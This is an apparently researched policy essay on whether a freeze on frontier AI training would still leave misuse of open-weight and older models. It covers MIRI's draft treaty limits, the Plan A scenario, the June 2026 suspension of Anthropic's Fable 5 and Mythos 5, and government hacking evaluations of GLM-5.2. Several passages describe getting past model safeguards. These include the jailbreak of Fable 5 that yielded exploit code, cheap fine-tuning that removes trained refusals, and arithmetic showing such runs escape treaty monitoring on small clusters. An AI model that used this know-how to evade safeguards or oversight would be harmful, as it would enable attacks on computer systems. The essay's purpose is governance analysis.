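# Whether Restraining Frontier AI Development Would Still Leave Misuse of Open-Weight and Older Models

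## The claim and what a freeze would cover

Frontier models are the most capable AI models at a given date. Under a proposed freeze on frontier AI, nobody would train a model more capable than the best that already exist. Proposals range from voluntary pauses by the leading companies to treaties that would bind every country with enough computer chips. Supporters usually worry most about losing control of a future system, but many also say a freeze would prevent disasters such as terrorism, war and dictatorship.

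The strongest version of the argument is that strong global coordination to stop frontier AI development would close every route to AI catastrophe. Researchers who favour a freeze usually claim less in print. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, a research agenda from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Barnett and Scher (2025) name four routes: AI systems could escape human control; malicious or careless people could use AI to cause mass harm, for example with biological weapons; great powers could go to war over AI; or a harmful order, such as a global dictatorship, could become permanent. They rate the risk remaining under a worldwide halt as low for the first three and moderate for permanent dictatorship, and they list "not a complete strategy" among the halt's drawbacks.

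The low rating for misuse is the part in dispute. Opponents of a pause object that misuse needs no new model. A person who wants to break into a hospital's computers can use one of the many existing models that anyone can download. *The Perils of Pausing AI*, an opinion piece in the Washington Free Beacon, says those who want a pause are "already too late", because hackers already use downloadable models. The libertarian Cato Institute (2026) adds that attackers can make up for a weaker model with more human labour.

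The policy researcher Helen Toner explains the reasoning behind the objection in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*. A policy can target the moving frontier or a fixed level of capability, such as the ability to help a novice attack a power grid. Reaching the frontier costs more every year, while reaching any fixed level costs less, so a skill that once needed a world-class computing cluster may run on a gaming laptop a couple of years later. Misuse depends on fixed levels. Toner is arguing against the hope of keeping dangerous models out of bad hands indefinitely, not against a freeze, and expressly exempts the risk of AI takeover, but the same reasoning applies to misuse under a freeze. A freeze leaves an attack within reach if the skill it requires is already below the frontier when the freeze begins. If the attack requires a skill above the frontier, a freeze can keep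 it out of reach until someone finds a cheaper way to attain that level of capability.

### How a model is made, and what a download hands over

A modern AI model is a large network of simple computing units. Its weights are the numbers that set how strongly each unit affects others, and together they determine how the model behaves. Developers set these weights in two main stages, described in *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026).

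In base training, also called pre-training, the developer feeds the network a huge amount of text, images or sound, and an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly each time the network makes a mistake. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Engineers measure the computation used in a training run by counting its arithmetic operations, or FLOP.

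Post-training then turns the base model into something useful. The developer shows it examples of good answers, or rewards it for succeeding at tasks such as writing code. This needs far less computation than base training. Fine-tuning is post-training on a small scale, and people other than the developer can do it. One post-training method, distillation, trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Bengio and colleagues cite a reported cost of about $10,000, excluding base training, for fine-tuning the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 this way. They also found that recent gains in capability have come increasingly from post-training and from letting models compute for longer before they answer. A rule that covers only base training would miss both sources of improvement.

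How much control a developer has over a model after training depends on who holds the weights. With a closed model, the weights stay on servers that the developer controls, and users send requests to them. The developer can therefore combine several safeguards against misuse. It can use post-training to teach the model to refuse harmful requests, filter inputs and outputs, monitor for suspicious patterns, and ban abusive accounts. *International AI Safety Report Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) reports that sophisticated attackers given ten attempts still got past safeguards about half the time. But a developer who notices a problem can act on it for every user at once. In April 2025, after outside testers found that an update to OpenAI's GPT-4o flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, the company went back to the previous version.

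An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and alter. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) compares the GPT-4o episode with OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading more than three million times a month and which the company could not have taken back. An open-weight model runs on the user's own machine or on rented servers, so requests never reach the developer and there is no account to ban. The user can leave external filters off and can weaken or remove the trained refusals by fine-tuning. A hosting site can delete its copy, which deters casual users, but it cannot delete the copies people have already downloaded. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev et al., 2026) points out that a company can release a closed model's weights later, but nobody can undo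 the release.

Capabilities then spread from the few who first had them to many others, a process called diffusion. Tse and colleagues distinguish ordinary users, skilled developers, professional teams, and actors with resources like those of an AI company. How these groups interact matters most, because an ordinary user need not know how to remove safeguards if a professional team has already done so and posted the result. In *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel count thousands of models altered this way on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. But the largest open-weight models take substantial computing power and expertise to run and retrain, so Tse and colleagues expect misuse of those models to concentrate among well-resourced actors. This constraint weakens as hardware gets cheaper and smaller models improve.

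### Three designs of restraint

People use "pause", "halt" and "freeze" for quite different arrangements, and the differences decide how much misuse each would leave.

The loosest arrangement is a company pause, in which one or more leading developers stop some of their own work and nothing binds anyone else. In August 2026 OpenAI paused portions of its work on Astra, then its latest model, over what Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) described as cyber concerns. The company said it would still release the model eventually. Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns for restraint, told Axios that "it will take more than a unilateral temporary pause". Barnett and Scher argue similarly that a halt in one country would provide time, but that other countries would eventually advance their own systems. Thousands of AI company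 employees asked for something milder in a July 2026 letter, which called on Washington to support tools for pacing the frontier. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had spoken to many of them, told Fortune (2026) that "they don't want a pause", but wanted to be able to slow down later with a third party's support.

A training cap, as used here, is a worldwide rule that forbids new training above a stated amount of computation. Miotti (2023) drafted such a rule as a treaty in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*. The draft lists both human misuse and uncontrolled AI among the dangers it addresses, and it provides for lowering the limit over time because better algorithms achieve the same results with fewer operations. It also covers the possession and use of systems above the limit, whereas a cap on training alone applies only to future training runs and not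 to existing models.

An extended cap combines that rule with limits on AI research, post-training and the release of weights. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), another draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, combines a cap with limits on research and on large-scale post-training of older models. The draft limits computation because it is easy to define and measure, but says that limiting what the systems can do would be preferable. It also accepts the objection's central point, that nobody can feasibly stop people from using weights already released openly, though it considers it feasible to prevent large modifications. Barnett and Scher list how to prevent dangerous new releases as a research question, along with how much proliferation would make a halt unworkable.

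| | Company pause | Training cap | Extended cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| New frontier training | Stops at the companies taking part | Stops everywhere | Stops everywhere |
| Post-training of existing models | Continues elsewhere | Continues | Continues on a small scale |
| New releases of weights | Continue elsewhere | Continue, including weights of closed models trained before the cap | Stop, or need permission |
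| Copies people have already downloaded | Stay in use | Stay in use | Stay in use |

The table assumes full compliance, which makes all three designs look more effective than they would be. Even so, the bottom row does not change. Barnett and Scher's low rating for misuse belongs near or beyond the right-hand column, because the halt they have in mind may need to cover post-training and deployment as well as base training. Applying that rating to a plain training cap would be a mistake, and applying it to a company pause would be a worse one.

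### Whether misuse continues, grows or becomes catastrophic

Residual misuse, the misuse that would remain possible under a training cap, raises three questions that people often run together.

Misuse could continue at today's level when a freeze began, because the model files would still exist and people could still do with them whatever they can do now. Better policing or better-defended computers might reduce the harm, but a freeze would provide neither.

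It is harder to say whether misuse would grow during a freeze. Bengio and colleagues estimate that open-weight models trail the best closed ones by less than a year, and a cap that stops the leaders may leave the followers room to catch up. Post-training can also improve existing models. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 468*, reports on software from the start-up Intology that does AI research by itself. It scored 44.7% on PostTrainBench, a test of how well AI systems can improve an open-weight model, and with very large amounts of computation it beat the human baseline. This is in tension with a remark in Astral Codex Ten's blog essay *Open Questions On Open Weights* that people who hold open weights can use a model "but not improve upon it". The remark is more accurate about building the next frontier model than about getting more out of the present one. Toner raises the possibility that somebody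 discovers a technique that suddenly makes models already in circulation much better at hacking, which would require no further base training.

Whether misuse could become catastrophic is a separate question. Toner uses the word for attacks that kill thousands or millions of people, a sensible threshold here. Fraud could grow for decades and ruin a great many people without approaching that threshold, while a single engineered pathogen could exceed it. Evidence that criminals use old models every day therefore does not show that catastrophic misuse would remain possible under a freeze, nor does the absence of a catastrophe so far rule it out.

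### Uplift and the two comparisons

Uplift is how much better a person does at a harmful task with a model than with other available means, such as a search engine. Assessing a freeze requires two such comparisons.

To illustrate with invented figures, suppose that 2 in 100 novices could complete some dangerous laboratory task with textbooks and a search engine. With the models available on the day of the freeze, 5 in 100 could. With the models that five more years of development would have produced, 40 in 100 could. Existing models then add 3 successes per hundred, and the freeze removes none of them, but it prevents the 35 more that later models would have added. A critic who says that misuse survives and a supporter who says that the freeze prevents most of it would both be right. However, the freeze closes the route only if the uplift from existing models is close to zero or too small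 to matter. If post-training during the freeze raised the 5 to 15, the surviving uplift would rise from 3 to 13 and the benefit of the freeze would fall from 35 to 25.

The world without the freeze is easy to forget because nobody can observe it. A forum essay, *AI will make biological extinction risks worse before it makes them better*, predicts that biological risk in 2036 will be higher if AI keeps improving than if it had stopped, because faster science would put lethal knowledge within reach even if no AI took part in making the pathogen. This forecast is open to dispute because defence would also improve in that world. The Cato Institute argues that access to frontier models keeps defenders ahead of attackers. If so, stopping development has a drawback that the invented figures leave out.

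It is also hard to decide what counts as "the other means available" in the world without the model. Bengio and colleagues describe a common approach that looks at marginal risk, the amount a release adds to the risk from existing models and other technologies. This is a reasonable way to judge one release, but if the baseline includes last year's open-weight models, each new one may look nearly harmless while the total risk climbs, as they also acknowledge. The baseline for residual misuse should therefore exclude such models and include only the books, search engines and human help that people would have had without them. Few studies measure this well. Tse and colleagues note that most evaluations make no systematic comparison with existing tools, and a workshop report by the Federation of American Scientists (2026) found that gaps in data and testing make it hard to set credible baselines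 for biology.

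## A draft treaty and the models it leaves in use

How much misuse a freeze would leave depends on what people could still lawfully do with the models they already have. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published in November 2025, sets numerical limits, so readers can calculate what it would allow in particular cases. Its main purpose is to prevent superintelligence, which it defines as AI capable enough to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. The United States and China would lead a coalition of states, and a technical body would update the rules, subject to a veto by either country.

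### The limits in numbers

The draft sets thresholds at 10²², 10²³ and 10²⁴ FLOP (10²² is a 1 followed by 22 zeros). The right-hand column of the table shows how long 16 Nvidia H100s, a common AI chip, would take to reach each threshold at the speed MIRI assumes.

| Size of run (FLOP) | Base training of a new model | Post-training, including any further training of an older model | Time on 16 H100s |
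|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 10²² | Free | Free | Up to 7.3 days |
| 10²² to 10²³ | Needs approval | Needs approval | 7.3 to 73 days |
| 10²³ to 10²⁴ | Needs approval | Banned | 73 days to 2 years |
| Above 10²⁴ | Banned | Banned | More than 2 years |

To get a training run approved, the developer's government would have to give the technical body the training code and access to the data. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to agree before training began. The run could use only methods on an approved list. The technical body could pause it if the model showed worrying abilities, and could search the data for signs that somebody was training the model for a dangerous task. The body could also grant exemptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars.

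Many models already in use were trained with more computation than the upper limit allows. MIRI estimates that two open-weight models, the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, took about 4 × 10²⁴ and 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP respectively, and it counts between 50 and 100 models above 10²⁴ by mid-2025. It set the limit low as a buffer against better training methods. Older open-weight models normally become less appealing for misuse as better ones replace them, but under the draft, the best of them would at first be more capable than any new model that people could lawfully train.

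The MIRI draft would also require any linked group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, to be in a declared and monitored site. Smaller groups could stay where they were, and single chips would never have to be registered. MIRI chose this threshold because few individuals own that many chips and because smaller clusters are harder to find. The treaty text gives governments 120 days to bring every larger cluster into a monitored site, but in an appendix's timetable, clusters of about 16 chips remain unregistered until the second year.

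### Running the models that already exist

Almost all these rules concern training, and using a finished model (inference) would remain legal. Companies could keep offering their existing closed models, and anyone with a copy of an open-weight model could keep running it, which MIRI concedes nobody can feasibly prevent. MIRI adds that controls on inference would need more invasive measures. Inspectors can tell fairly easily whether a data centre is training a new model, but it is much harder to tell whether an existing model is doing something dangerous.

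In the monitored sites, inspectors would at least know what kind of work the chips were doing. One method is to slow the connections between chips, because training needs much faster connections than inference does. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, a design published on MIRI's website, goes further and proposes network taps that would record the chips' activity. Checks on random samples of these records would show whether the site was running only approved models for permitted uses. Governments could use such a system to keep a dangerous open-weight model out of large data centres.

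It would not help with smaller clusters. Sixteen H100s have 1,280 gigabytes of memory. At one byte per weight, a common format for running large models, they can hold a model with about a trillion weights and have some working memory left. A small group with money could therefore run even a very large open-weight model on hardware that nobody monitors.

None of the draft's fifteen articles restricts the release of weights. Companies could therefore still release the weights of closed models they had trained before the agreement, which makes the draft looser on this point than the extended cap described in the previous section. The draft comes closest to addressing the issue in a list of preparatory steps, which suggests that the United States work with China on standards for open weights and biological and similar weapons.

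A separate rule could fill the gap. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes tiers of openness, in which a developer could release a model's weights only after showing that release was safe enough given the model's abilities and the likely threats. That would work for models that are still closed when the agreement begins, but not for those already released.

### What a small training run can change

People who misuse an open-weight model often want to alter it first, usually to remove its trained refusals. Whether the draft would stop them depends on how much computation the alteration takes. A standard rule of thumb gives the answer:

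total FLOP ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

Parameters here are the model's weights. Many large models use only some of their weights for any given piece of text, and the ones in use are the active parameters. Tokens are the fragments into which a model divides text, each about three-quarters of an English word on average. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per active parameter for each token. Making a prediction takes about two, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to correct the weights takes about four more.

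Suppose someone fine-tunes a model with 40 billion active parameters on 100 million tokens, roughly the text of 750 long books:

6 × (4 × 10¹⁰) × 10⁸ = 2.4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP

This is about 1/400 of the level at which monitoring starts and about 1/4,000 of the level at which post-training is banned. At MIRI's assumed speed, 16 H100s would finish in about 25 minutes. Real runs are less efficient, but even at a tenth of that speed the job would take about four hours. Retraining every weight of a very large model takes more memory than 16 H100s have, but people usually avoid this limit by training a small set of added weights and leaving the original ones unchanged.

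Removing refusals generally requires far less text than this, so the draft would barely restrict this kind of harmful fine-tuning. The fine-tuning would break none of the treaty's limits, and inspectors would not see it on a small cluster. A country could still criminalize it under its own laws, but it would need a way to catch people other than monitoring chips.

The draft would restrict larger runs. Monitoring would begin at about 42 billion tokens for the same model, and training it on a trillion tokens would take 2.4 × 10²³ FLOP, more than twice the limit for post-training. Size matters because a small run mostly brings out abilities the model already has, whereas a large one can add new knowledge and skills. This distinction is only rough, though. A model can gain a dangerous skill without a new base model, as GLM-5.3 did with hacking, and the draft would prevent this only where the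 extra training was large.

Some useful runs would need approval but would not be banned. The fine-tuning of DeepSeek-V3 described earlier, for example, reportedly cost about $10,000. If an H100 costs $2 an hour to rent, that buys 5,000 chip-hours, or about 1.8 × 10²² FLOP at MIRI's assumed speed, which is less than a fifth of the banned amount.

Someone prepared to break the rules could go further on unmonitored chips. MIRI argues that illegal base training on a small cluster is impractical because 16 H100s would need two years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP. That argument is much weaker for the post-training limit, which the same cluster could reach in about ten weeks. The limits also apply to each run separately, and the draft has no rule for adding up several runs on the same model. So MIRI's claim that large modifications are preventable seems right for companies but too optimistic for a patient,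 well-funded group.

### How better algorithms loosen a fixed limit

Models can still become more capable under a limit on computation, because researchers keep finding better training methods and data. The MIRI draft cites a 2024 estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year.

If this continued under a fixed cap, after about a year and a half an approved run of 10²⁴ FLOP could produce a model as capable as gpt-oss-120b, which took about five times as much compute. In a little under six years, a run of 10²² FLOP could do the same. Such a run would need no approval and would take a week on 16 H100s. By then a small group could make a model of that level instead of downloading one.

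This calculation extrapolates from an average, and progress could be faster or slower. MIRI points out that the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, saved about as much computation by itself as two ordinary years of progress. But a commenter on a rival plan from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, discussed below, attributes about 90% of algorithmic progress to factors that depend on scale. If the gains appear mainly in large training runs, small runs would catch up more slowly than calculated.

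MIRI's draft treaty would restrict research as well as computation. The restrictions would cover work that makes general-purpose models much more capable or much cheaper to train, work on training a model across many scattered sites, and the design of better AI chips. The technical body would decide which of this work to ban and which to allow under supervision. Governments would have to stop people from funding, teaching or publishing banned work. If better methods appeared anyway, the technical body could immediately lower the computation limits for thirty days. The lower limits would stay in place after that only if the United States and China both agreed.

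Enforcement would rely on knowing who the researchers are. MIRI estimates that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 of them, few enough for governments to interview many and track where they work. However, millions of people have basic technical knowledge of AI. MIRI expects intelligence agencies to notice large secret projects, but accepts that a smaller one might need only a few researchers and ordinary hardware.

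The research rules would slow the improvement of models already in circulation, but they target work that leads towards superintelligence or makes violations harder to detect, not misuse. A better way to remove refusals, or a set of training examples that makes a model slightly better at fraud, would probably fall outside them. So would better prompting, which changes no weights. MIRI recognises that a new prompting method could make an old model much better at some critical task, and would have the technical body watch for this. That would give governments some warning, but they still could not withdraw the model.

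### What MIRI claims about misuse

MIRI says a halt would be "an effective tool" against several dangers besides loss of control, including the misuse of powerful AI. It mainly means future systems. For example, it says malicious people might use more capable models to launch large cyberattacks or create new biological weapons, though it thinks humanity could probably survive such disasters. Read this way, the claim is plausible, but it does not apply to the models that attackers already have.

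The MIRI draft lists human misuse among the problems people would need to work on during a halt, and suggests strong controls on misuse and proliferation as a condition for ending the halt. It also says that if somebody has already trained a model that could cause catastrophic harm through inference, governments must control inference as well as training.

That condition makes the starting date very important. If the most dangerous model is still closed when the agreement begins, its developer can keep monitoring users, and governments can restrict who has access. If its weights are already public, governments can control its use in large data centres but not on the small clusters that the draft leaves unregulated. If the same agreement were signed a year later, more models would already have been released.

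### Plan A and access without downloads

Some proposals for restraint would slow AI progress without stopping it. In July 2026 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2040: Plan A*, a year-by-year story of what its forecasters think governments should do. In the story, the United States and China agree to slow AI development, and superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. Rodriguez and Cox describe the extra decade as time to make AI safe and spread its power widely, in their introduction to an interview with the group's leader, Daniel Kokotajlo.

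The plan would spread power by giving people access to models, not copies of them. Scott Alexander, a blogger who wrote some of the scenario's text, explains in *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that companies would train and host their models in data centres that both countries could inspect. The two governments would raise a limit on capability in step, and everyone in the world could use the resulting models. According to *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A*, companies would also have to publish their algorithms. But they would keep the weights private, partly because users could otherwise train away the safeguards.

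Plan A is therefore stricter than MIRI's draft on new releases but looser on new capability. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critical essay, reports that the plan bans further advanced open-weight models. One of the plan's authors replied that the plan "would still work OK" without the ban, but was comparing it with rival proposals, not estimating how much misuse would follow. Without the ban, each rise in the ceiling could add a stronger model to those anyone can download, and misuse would grow during the slowdown.

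Even with the ban, people would keep the open-weight models they already had. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement objected that publishing all research could make matters worse, because new techniques might make those old models dangerously capable. This is a serious problem for Plan A, which would require a leading company that found a much better training method to publish it. MIRI's draft would forbid anyone from publishing such a method.

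The planners' partial answer is to have progress come mostly from more computing power rather than better algorithms. They expect companies to invest less in algorithms that competitors can copy at once. This would help with misuse, because governments can't guard a published idea the way they can guard a data centre. But another commenter reports that one of the planners conceded on a podcast that regulation, not openness, would have to account for most of the slowdown. Protection against upgraded old models would then depend on regulators recognising risky techniques early, and the planners accept that some algorithmic progress would continue.

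Plan A also tolerates some untracked chips. Alexander reports an estimate that governments could locate 98.5% of existing AI chips, and that a country secretly using the remaining 1.5% would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. *Additional research for Plan A* acknowledges "substantial uncertainty" about such covert projects. Even if the estimate is right, it concerns a state trying to build a more powerful AI than anyone else has. The fine-tuning example above needed 16 chips for less than half an hour, so the chips left untracked could still supply a great many people who wanted to misuse an existing model, even if they were too few to give a country a decisive advantage within a decade.

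The plan's main protection against misuse is supervision. The newest models would run only in monitored data centres, so providers and governments could see dangerous requests and block them. For physical threats such as engineered pathogens, Alexander describes governments confining AI-assisted industry to special economic zones watched by all the countries involved. This might keep the most advanced biotechnology from people who would misuse it, but it would do much less to stop someone working in an ordinary laboratory with an older model on their own computer.

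Supervision on this scale would reduce users' privacy. According to *Is it Actually a Deal?*, only 100,000 H100-equivalents of computing power worldwide could run under a company's promise not to store users' requests, while as many as 100 billion could run without one. The essay objects that if most business and politics came to depend on AI, governments could read almost everything. Its author would like firmer guarantees of privacy, and the planner who replied was open to extending them. But requests that aren't stored can't be checked later for signs of an attack, so more privacy would weaken protection against misuse of the hosted models. The extra privacy would make no difference to people using old open-weight models.

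## The June 2026 order on Anthropic's models and the release of GLM-5.2

Governments can control a model far more easily when it runs on company servers than when people have downloaded it. In June 2026 the United States restricted two closed models in a single evening. The AI company Anthropic had released both on 9 June, built on the same underlying network. Claude Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic offered it only to a few trusted organisations for defending computer systems. On 12 June the Commerce Department required a licence for any foreign national to use either model, and Anthropic switched both off for everyone. Four days later the Chinese company Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.2, probably the most capable open-weight model at the time.

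It would be misleading in several ways to treat the two events as a small trial of a freeze, in which the best model is withdrawn and a downloadable one replaces it. But British and American government testers measured how good the replacement was, and their results help to show what would remain available under a freeze.

### The order and its reversal

The order came after researchers at Amazon found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they got the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic received the government's letter at 5:21 pm on 12 June, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published that day. The order applied to foreigners in the United States and abroad, including Anthropic's foreign employees.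 The company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for all customers. Its other models stayed available.

The letter was an "is informed" notice, which tells a single company that it now needs a licence for a particular export. Whether using a model counts as an export is unsettled. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that a user sends a prompt and gets a reply without receiving the weights or the code. The department has usually treated such cloud services as outside the export rules. The rules also exempt software that is already widely available.

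Access returned in stages. A letter of 26 June, quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), dropped the Mythos 5 licence requirement for a list of named organisations. The list had more than 100 organisations, all US companies or federal agencies, according to Bove's *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026). The government lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 worldwide on 1 July, after nearly three weeks. By then the company had trained a new filter that blocked Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases, though it also stopped more harmless coding requests. It had also promised the government early access to future models and prompt warning of serious ways around their safeguards.

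In its own tests, Anthropic found that several less capable models could identify the same vulnerabilities. One was Kimi K2.7 from Moonshot, a Chinese company that usually publishes its models' weights. Every model Anthropic tested could reproduce the one demonstrated exploit. Anthropic had an interest in minimizing the problem, but if its tests were sound, the order took away a capability that attackers could easily get from other models.

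### Why this was not a test of a training cap

The order restricted the use of two models but not training, so Anthropic and all its competitors could keep working on their next models. A training cap would do roughly the opposite, leaving Fable 5 in use but forbidding a larger successor. Three weeks is also too short to show how developers would respond to a lasting limit.

The order did not cause Z.ai to build GLM-5.2. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*, call the launch "the market's reply" and say the timing was no coincidence. Z.ai may well have timed the release deliberately, but it could not have trained such a large model overnight, and it had released the two previous versions in February and April. Graylin and Rosenwasser also date the release to 13 June, when only paying subscribers could use the model. Willison (2026), in *GLM-5.2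 is probably the most powerful text-only open weights LLM*, records that the weights followed on 16 June.

The order probably did more for demand. Shares in Z.ai, formerly Zhipu, rose 32.8% on the Monday after the announcement. In *Zhipu AI’s stock rockets after Chinese firm launches open-source GLM-5.2 model*, Chang connects the rise with the suspension of the American models. Graylin and Rosenwasser argue that cutting off access gives foreign governments and businesses a reason not to depend on American AI. They report that Chinese open-weight models went from under 2% of traffic in late 2024 on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models, to about 61% of usage among the top models in 2026. But the order is less than three weeks old and can explain little of that growth, and a business switching models for reliability isn't evidence of what attackers do.

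The episode is better evidence about the effects of a company pause. A government, or the company itself, can withdraw a closed model everywhere within hours, but people who want a substitute can then turn to open models that nobody can withdraw. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that a voluntary White House review of hacking risks likewise covered certain closed frontier models but, so far, reportedly no open ones.

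### How good the substitute was

GLM-5.2 has 753 billion weights and uses about 40 billion of them for each token. The full download is 1.51 terabytes. Z.ai seems to run the model in a more compact format that takes up about 750 gigabytes, which would fit on the 16 H100 chips that MIRI's draft treaty would leave unmonitored.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, compared GLM-5.2's hacking skills with those of older closed models. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* used two kinds of test. The first was a set of 70 narrow tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program or working out what a piece of compiled software does. Eighteen were suitable for a technical person with little security experience, 25 for an apprentice, 19 for a practitioner and eight for an expert with at least ten years' experience. Each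 model had five attempts at each task. GLM-5.2 did about as well, overall and at each level of difficulty, as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, the strongest closed models from four months earlier.

The second test was a simulated attack on a company network of about 20 machines. The attack had 32 steps, each depending on earlier ones, and AISI estimates that it would take a human expert about 20 hours. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, a model nearly seven months older. It matched Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. AISI could not tell whether the model lacked the hacking skill for the next step or the ability to keep a long plan going. AISI treats this result as weaker evidence than the results on the narrow tasks because it has fewer simulated networks to test on. The network also had no defenders, so the test cannot show how the model would perform against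 a well-protected company.

AISI concluded that the best open-weight models were four to seven months behind in hacking. In its unpublished tests of models from January to September 2025, the lag had been six to ten months. AISI probably underestimated the open-weight models slightly, because it made no special effort to get the best out of them.

The substitutes were also cheaper. One full run of the simulated attack cost about $85 with either Claude model, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, another Chinese open-weight model. V4-Pro was much less capable on this test. It did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had come out seven months earlier and was already behind the frontier then. But an attacker with a long list of poorly defended targets might prefer many cheap attempts to a few by a more capable model.

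The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), AISI's American counterpart, is part of the department that issued the June order. It downloaded GLM-5.2 and ran it on its own servers. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) again finds the model's hacking skills close to those of Opus 4.6, which is four months older, and reports that its overall abilities are similar to those of GPT-5.2, which is six months older.

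CAISI also tested Mythos Preview, a closed model that Anthropic had made available only to selected organisations since April. CAISI switched off the model's external filters to measure its full ability. The scores below are percentages.

| Test | Task | GLM-5.2 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | Turn known flaws in part of the Chrome browser into working attacks | 21.4 | 57.2 |
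| CTF Archive | Solve difficult hacking puzzles | 39.3 | 65.6 |
| PortBench | Rewrite software tools in another programming language | 41.7 | 80.1 |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Fix reported faults in real software | 75.3 | 89.6 |
| FrontierScience | Solve science olympiad problems | 74.5 | 83.0 |
| GPQA Diamond | Answer graduate-level science questions | 91.4 | 92.9 |

The two models perform almost equally on exam questions but differ widely in exploiting flaws and writing software. So GLM-5.2 was a good replacement for the closed models of the previous winter but a poor one for the best closed model of that spring. Reviews of its coding ability support this. *GLM-5.2 is the new best open model* cites a coding benchmark on which GLM-5.2 scores just below Claude Opus 4.8, and Fable 5 scores well above every other model.

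Safeguards can make a capable model less useful to attackers, and on this point GLM-5.2 had an advantage for them. CAISI gave it 30 openly malicious hacking requests, and it refused most of them, even when testers used publicly known jailbreaks. But it never refused any of ten tasks that involved building a working exploit without a stated criminal purpose. It answered sensitive biology questions more often and in more detail than the American models did, though less often than other Chinese models. CAISI measured only whether the model answered and how fully, not whether the answers were correct, so this result does not show that it could help anyone make a weapon. All these tests used only prompts and left the model's trained refusals in place, so CAISI describes its results as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model.

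### Why estimates of the lag differ

The research group Epoch AI measures the lag with an index that combines scores from benchmarks of many skills. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, it took the best open-weight model available and counted back to the last date on which the best closed model had not been clearly better. The lag averaged four months, compared with the three months Epoch had found for January 2023 to October 2025. The lag was greater on hacking alone. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, applies a similar index to Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, in October 2026. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, put Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind the closed frontier on 3 December and Amazon's Ergo 177 days behind.

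| Measurement | Open-weight model | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, narrow hacking tasks | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| AISI, simulated network attack | GLM-5.2 | Just under 7 months |
| CAISI, hacking | GLM-5.2 | About 4 months |
| CAISI, all skills | GLM-5.2 | About 6 months |
| Epoch AI, all skills, January to May 2026 | Best on each day | 4 months on average |
| Barry, hacking, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |
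| Raschka, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 93 days |

Some of the spread comes from the rule for deciding when one model has caught up with another. Epoch uses a generous rule. It recalculates the scores many times from random samples of the data and counts an open-weight model as level if it scores higher in at least 5% of the recalculations. If Epoch required a higher score outright, its average lag would rise from four months to six.

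The choice of test matters even more, because developers can train on questions like those in a public benchmark but have much less chance to prepare for a private one. Across 17 benchmarks in 2026, open-weight models were roughly four to six months behind on public tests and eight to ten months behind on private ones. For example, Z.ai placed GLM-5.2 between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 on standard coding benchmarks, but on a software test that CAISI wrote itself, the model did significantly worse than the older Opus 4.6.

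In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) warn against measuring every generation of models with a single set of benchmarks, because each benchmark suits the models of a particular era. Once most models score above 90% on a benchmark, as they do on GPQA Diamond, a large difference in ability may barely show in the scores.

The figures also depend on when the lag is measured. AISI compared release dates, so its figure is the lag on the day an open-weight model comes out, when the lag is shortest. Epoch's average includes all the weeks in which the best open-weight model was getting older. Every method measures the age of the closed models that open ones have now matched, and cannot be used to predict how long the newest closed model will stay ahead. AISI makes this caveat about Mythos Preview, whose jump in ability open-weight developers had not yet reproduced.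 Epoch adds that companies do not always release their best models, so the true lag may be longer than its index suggests.

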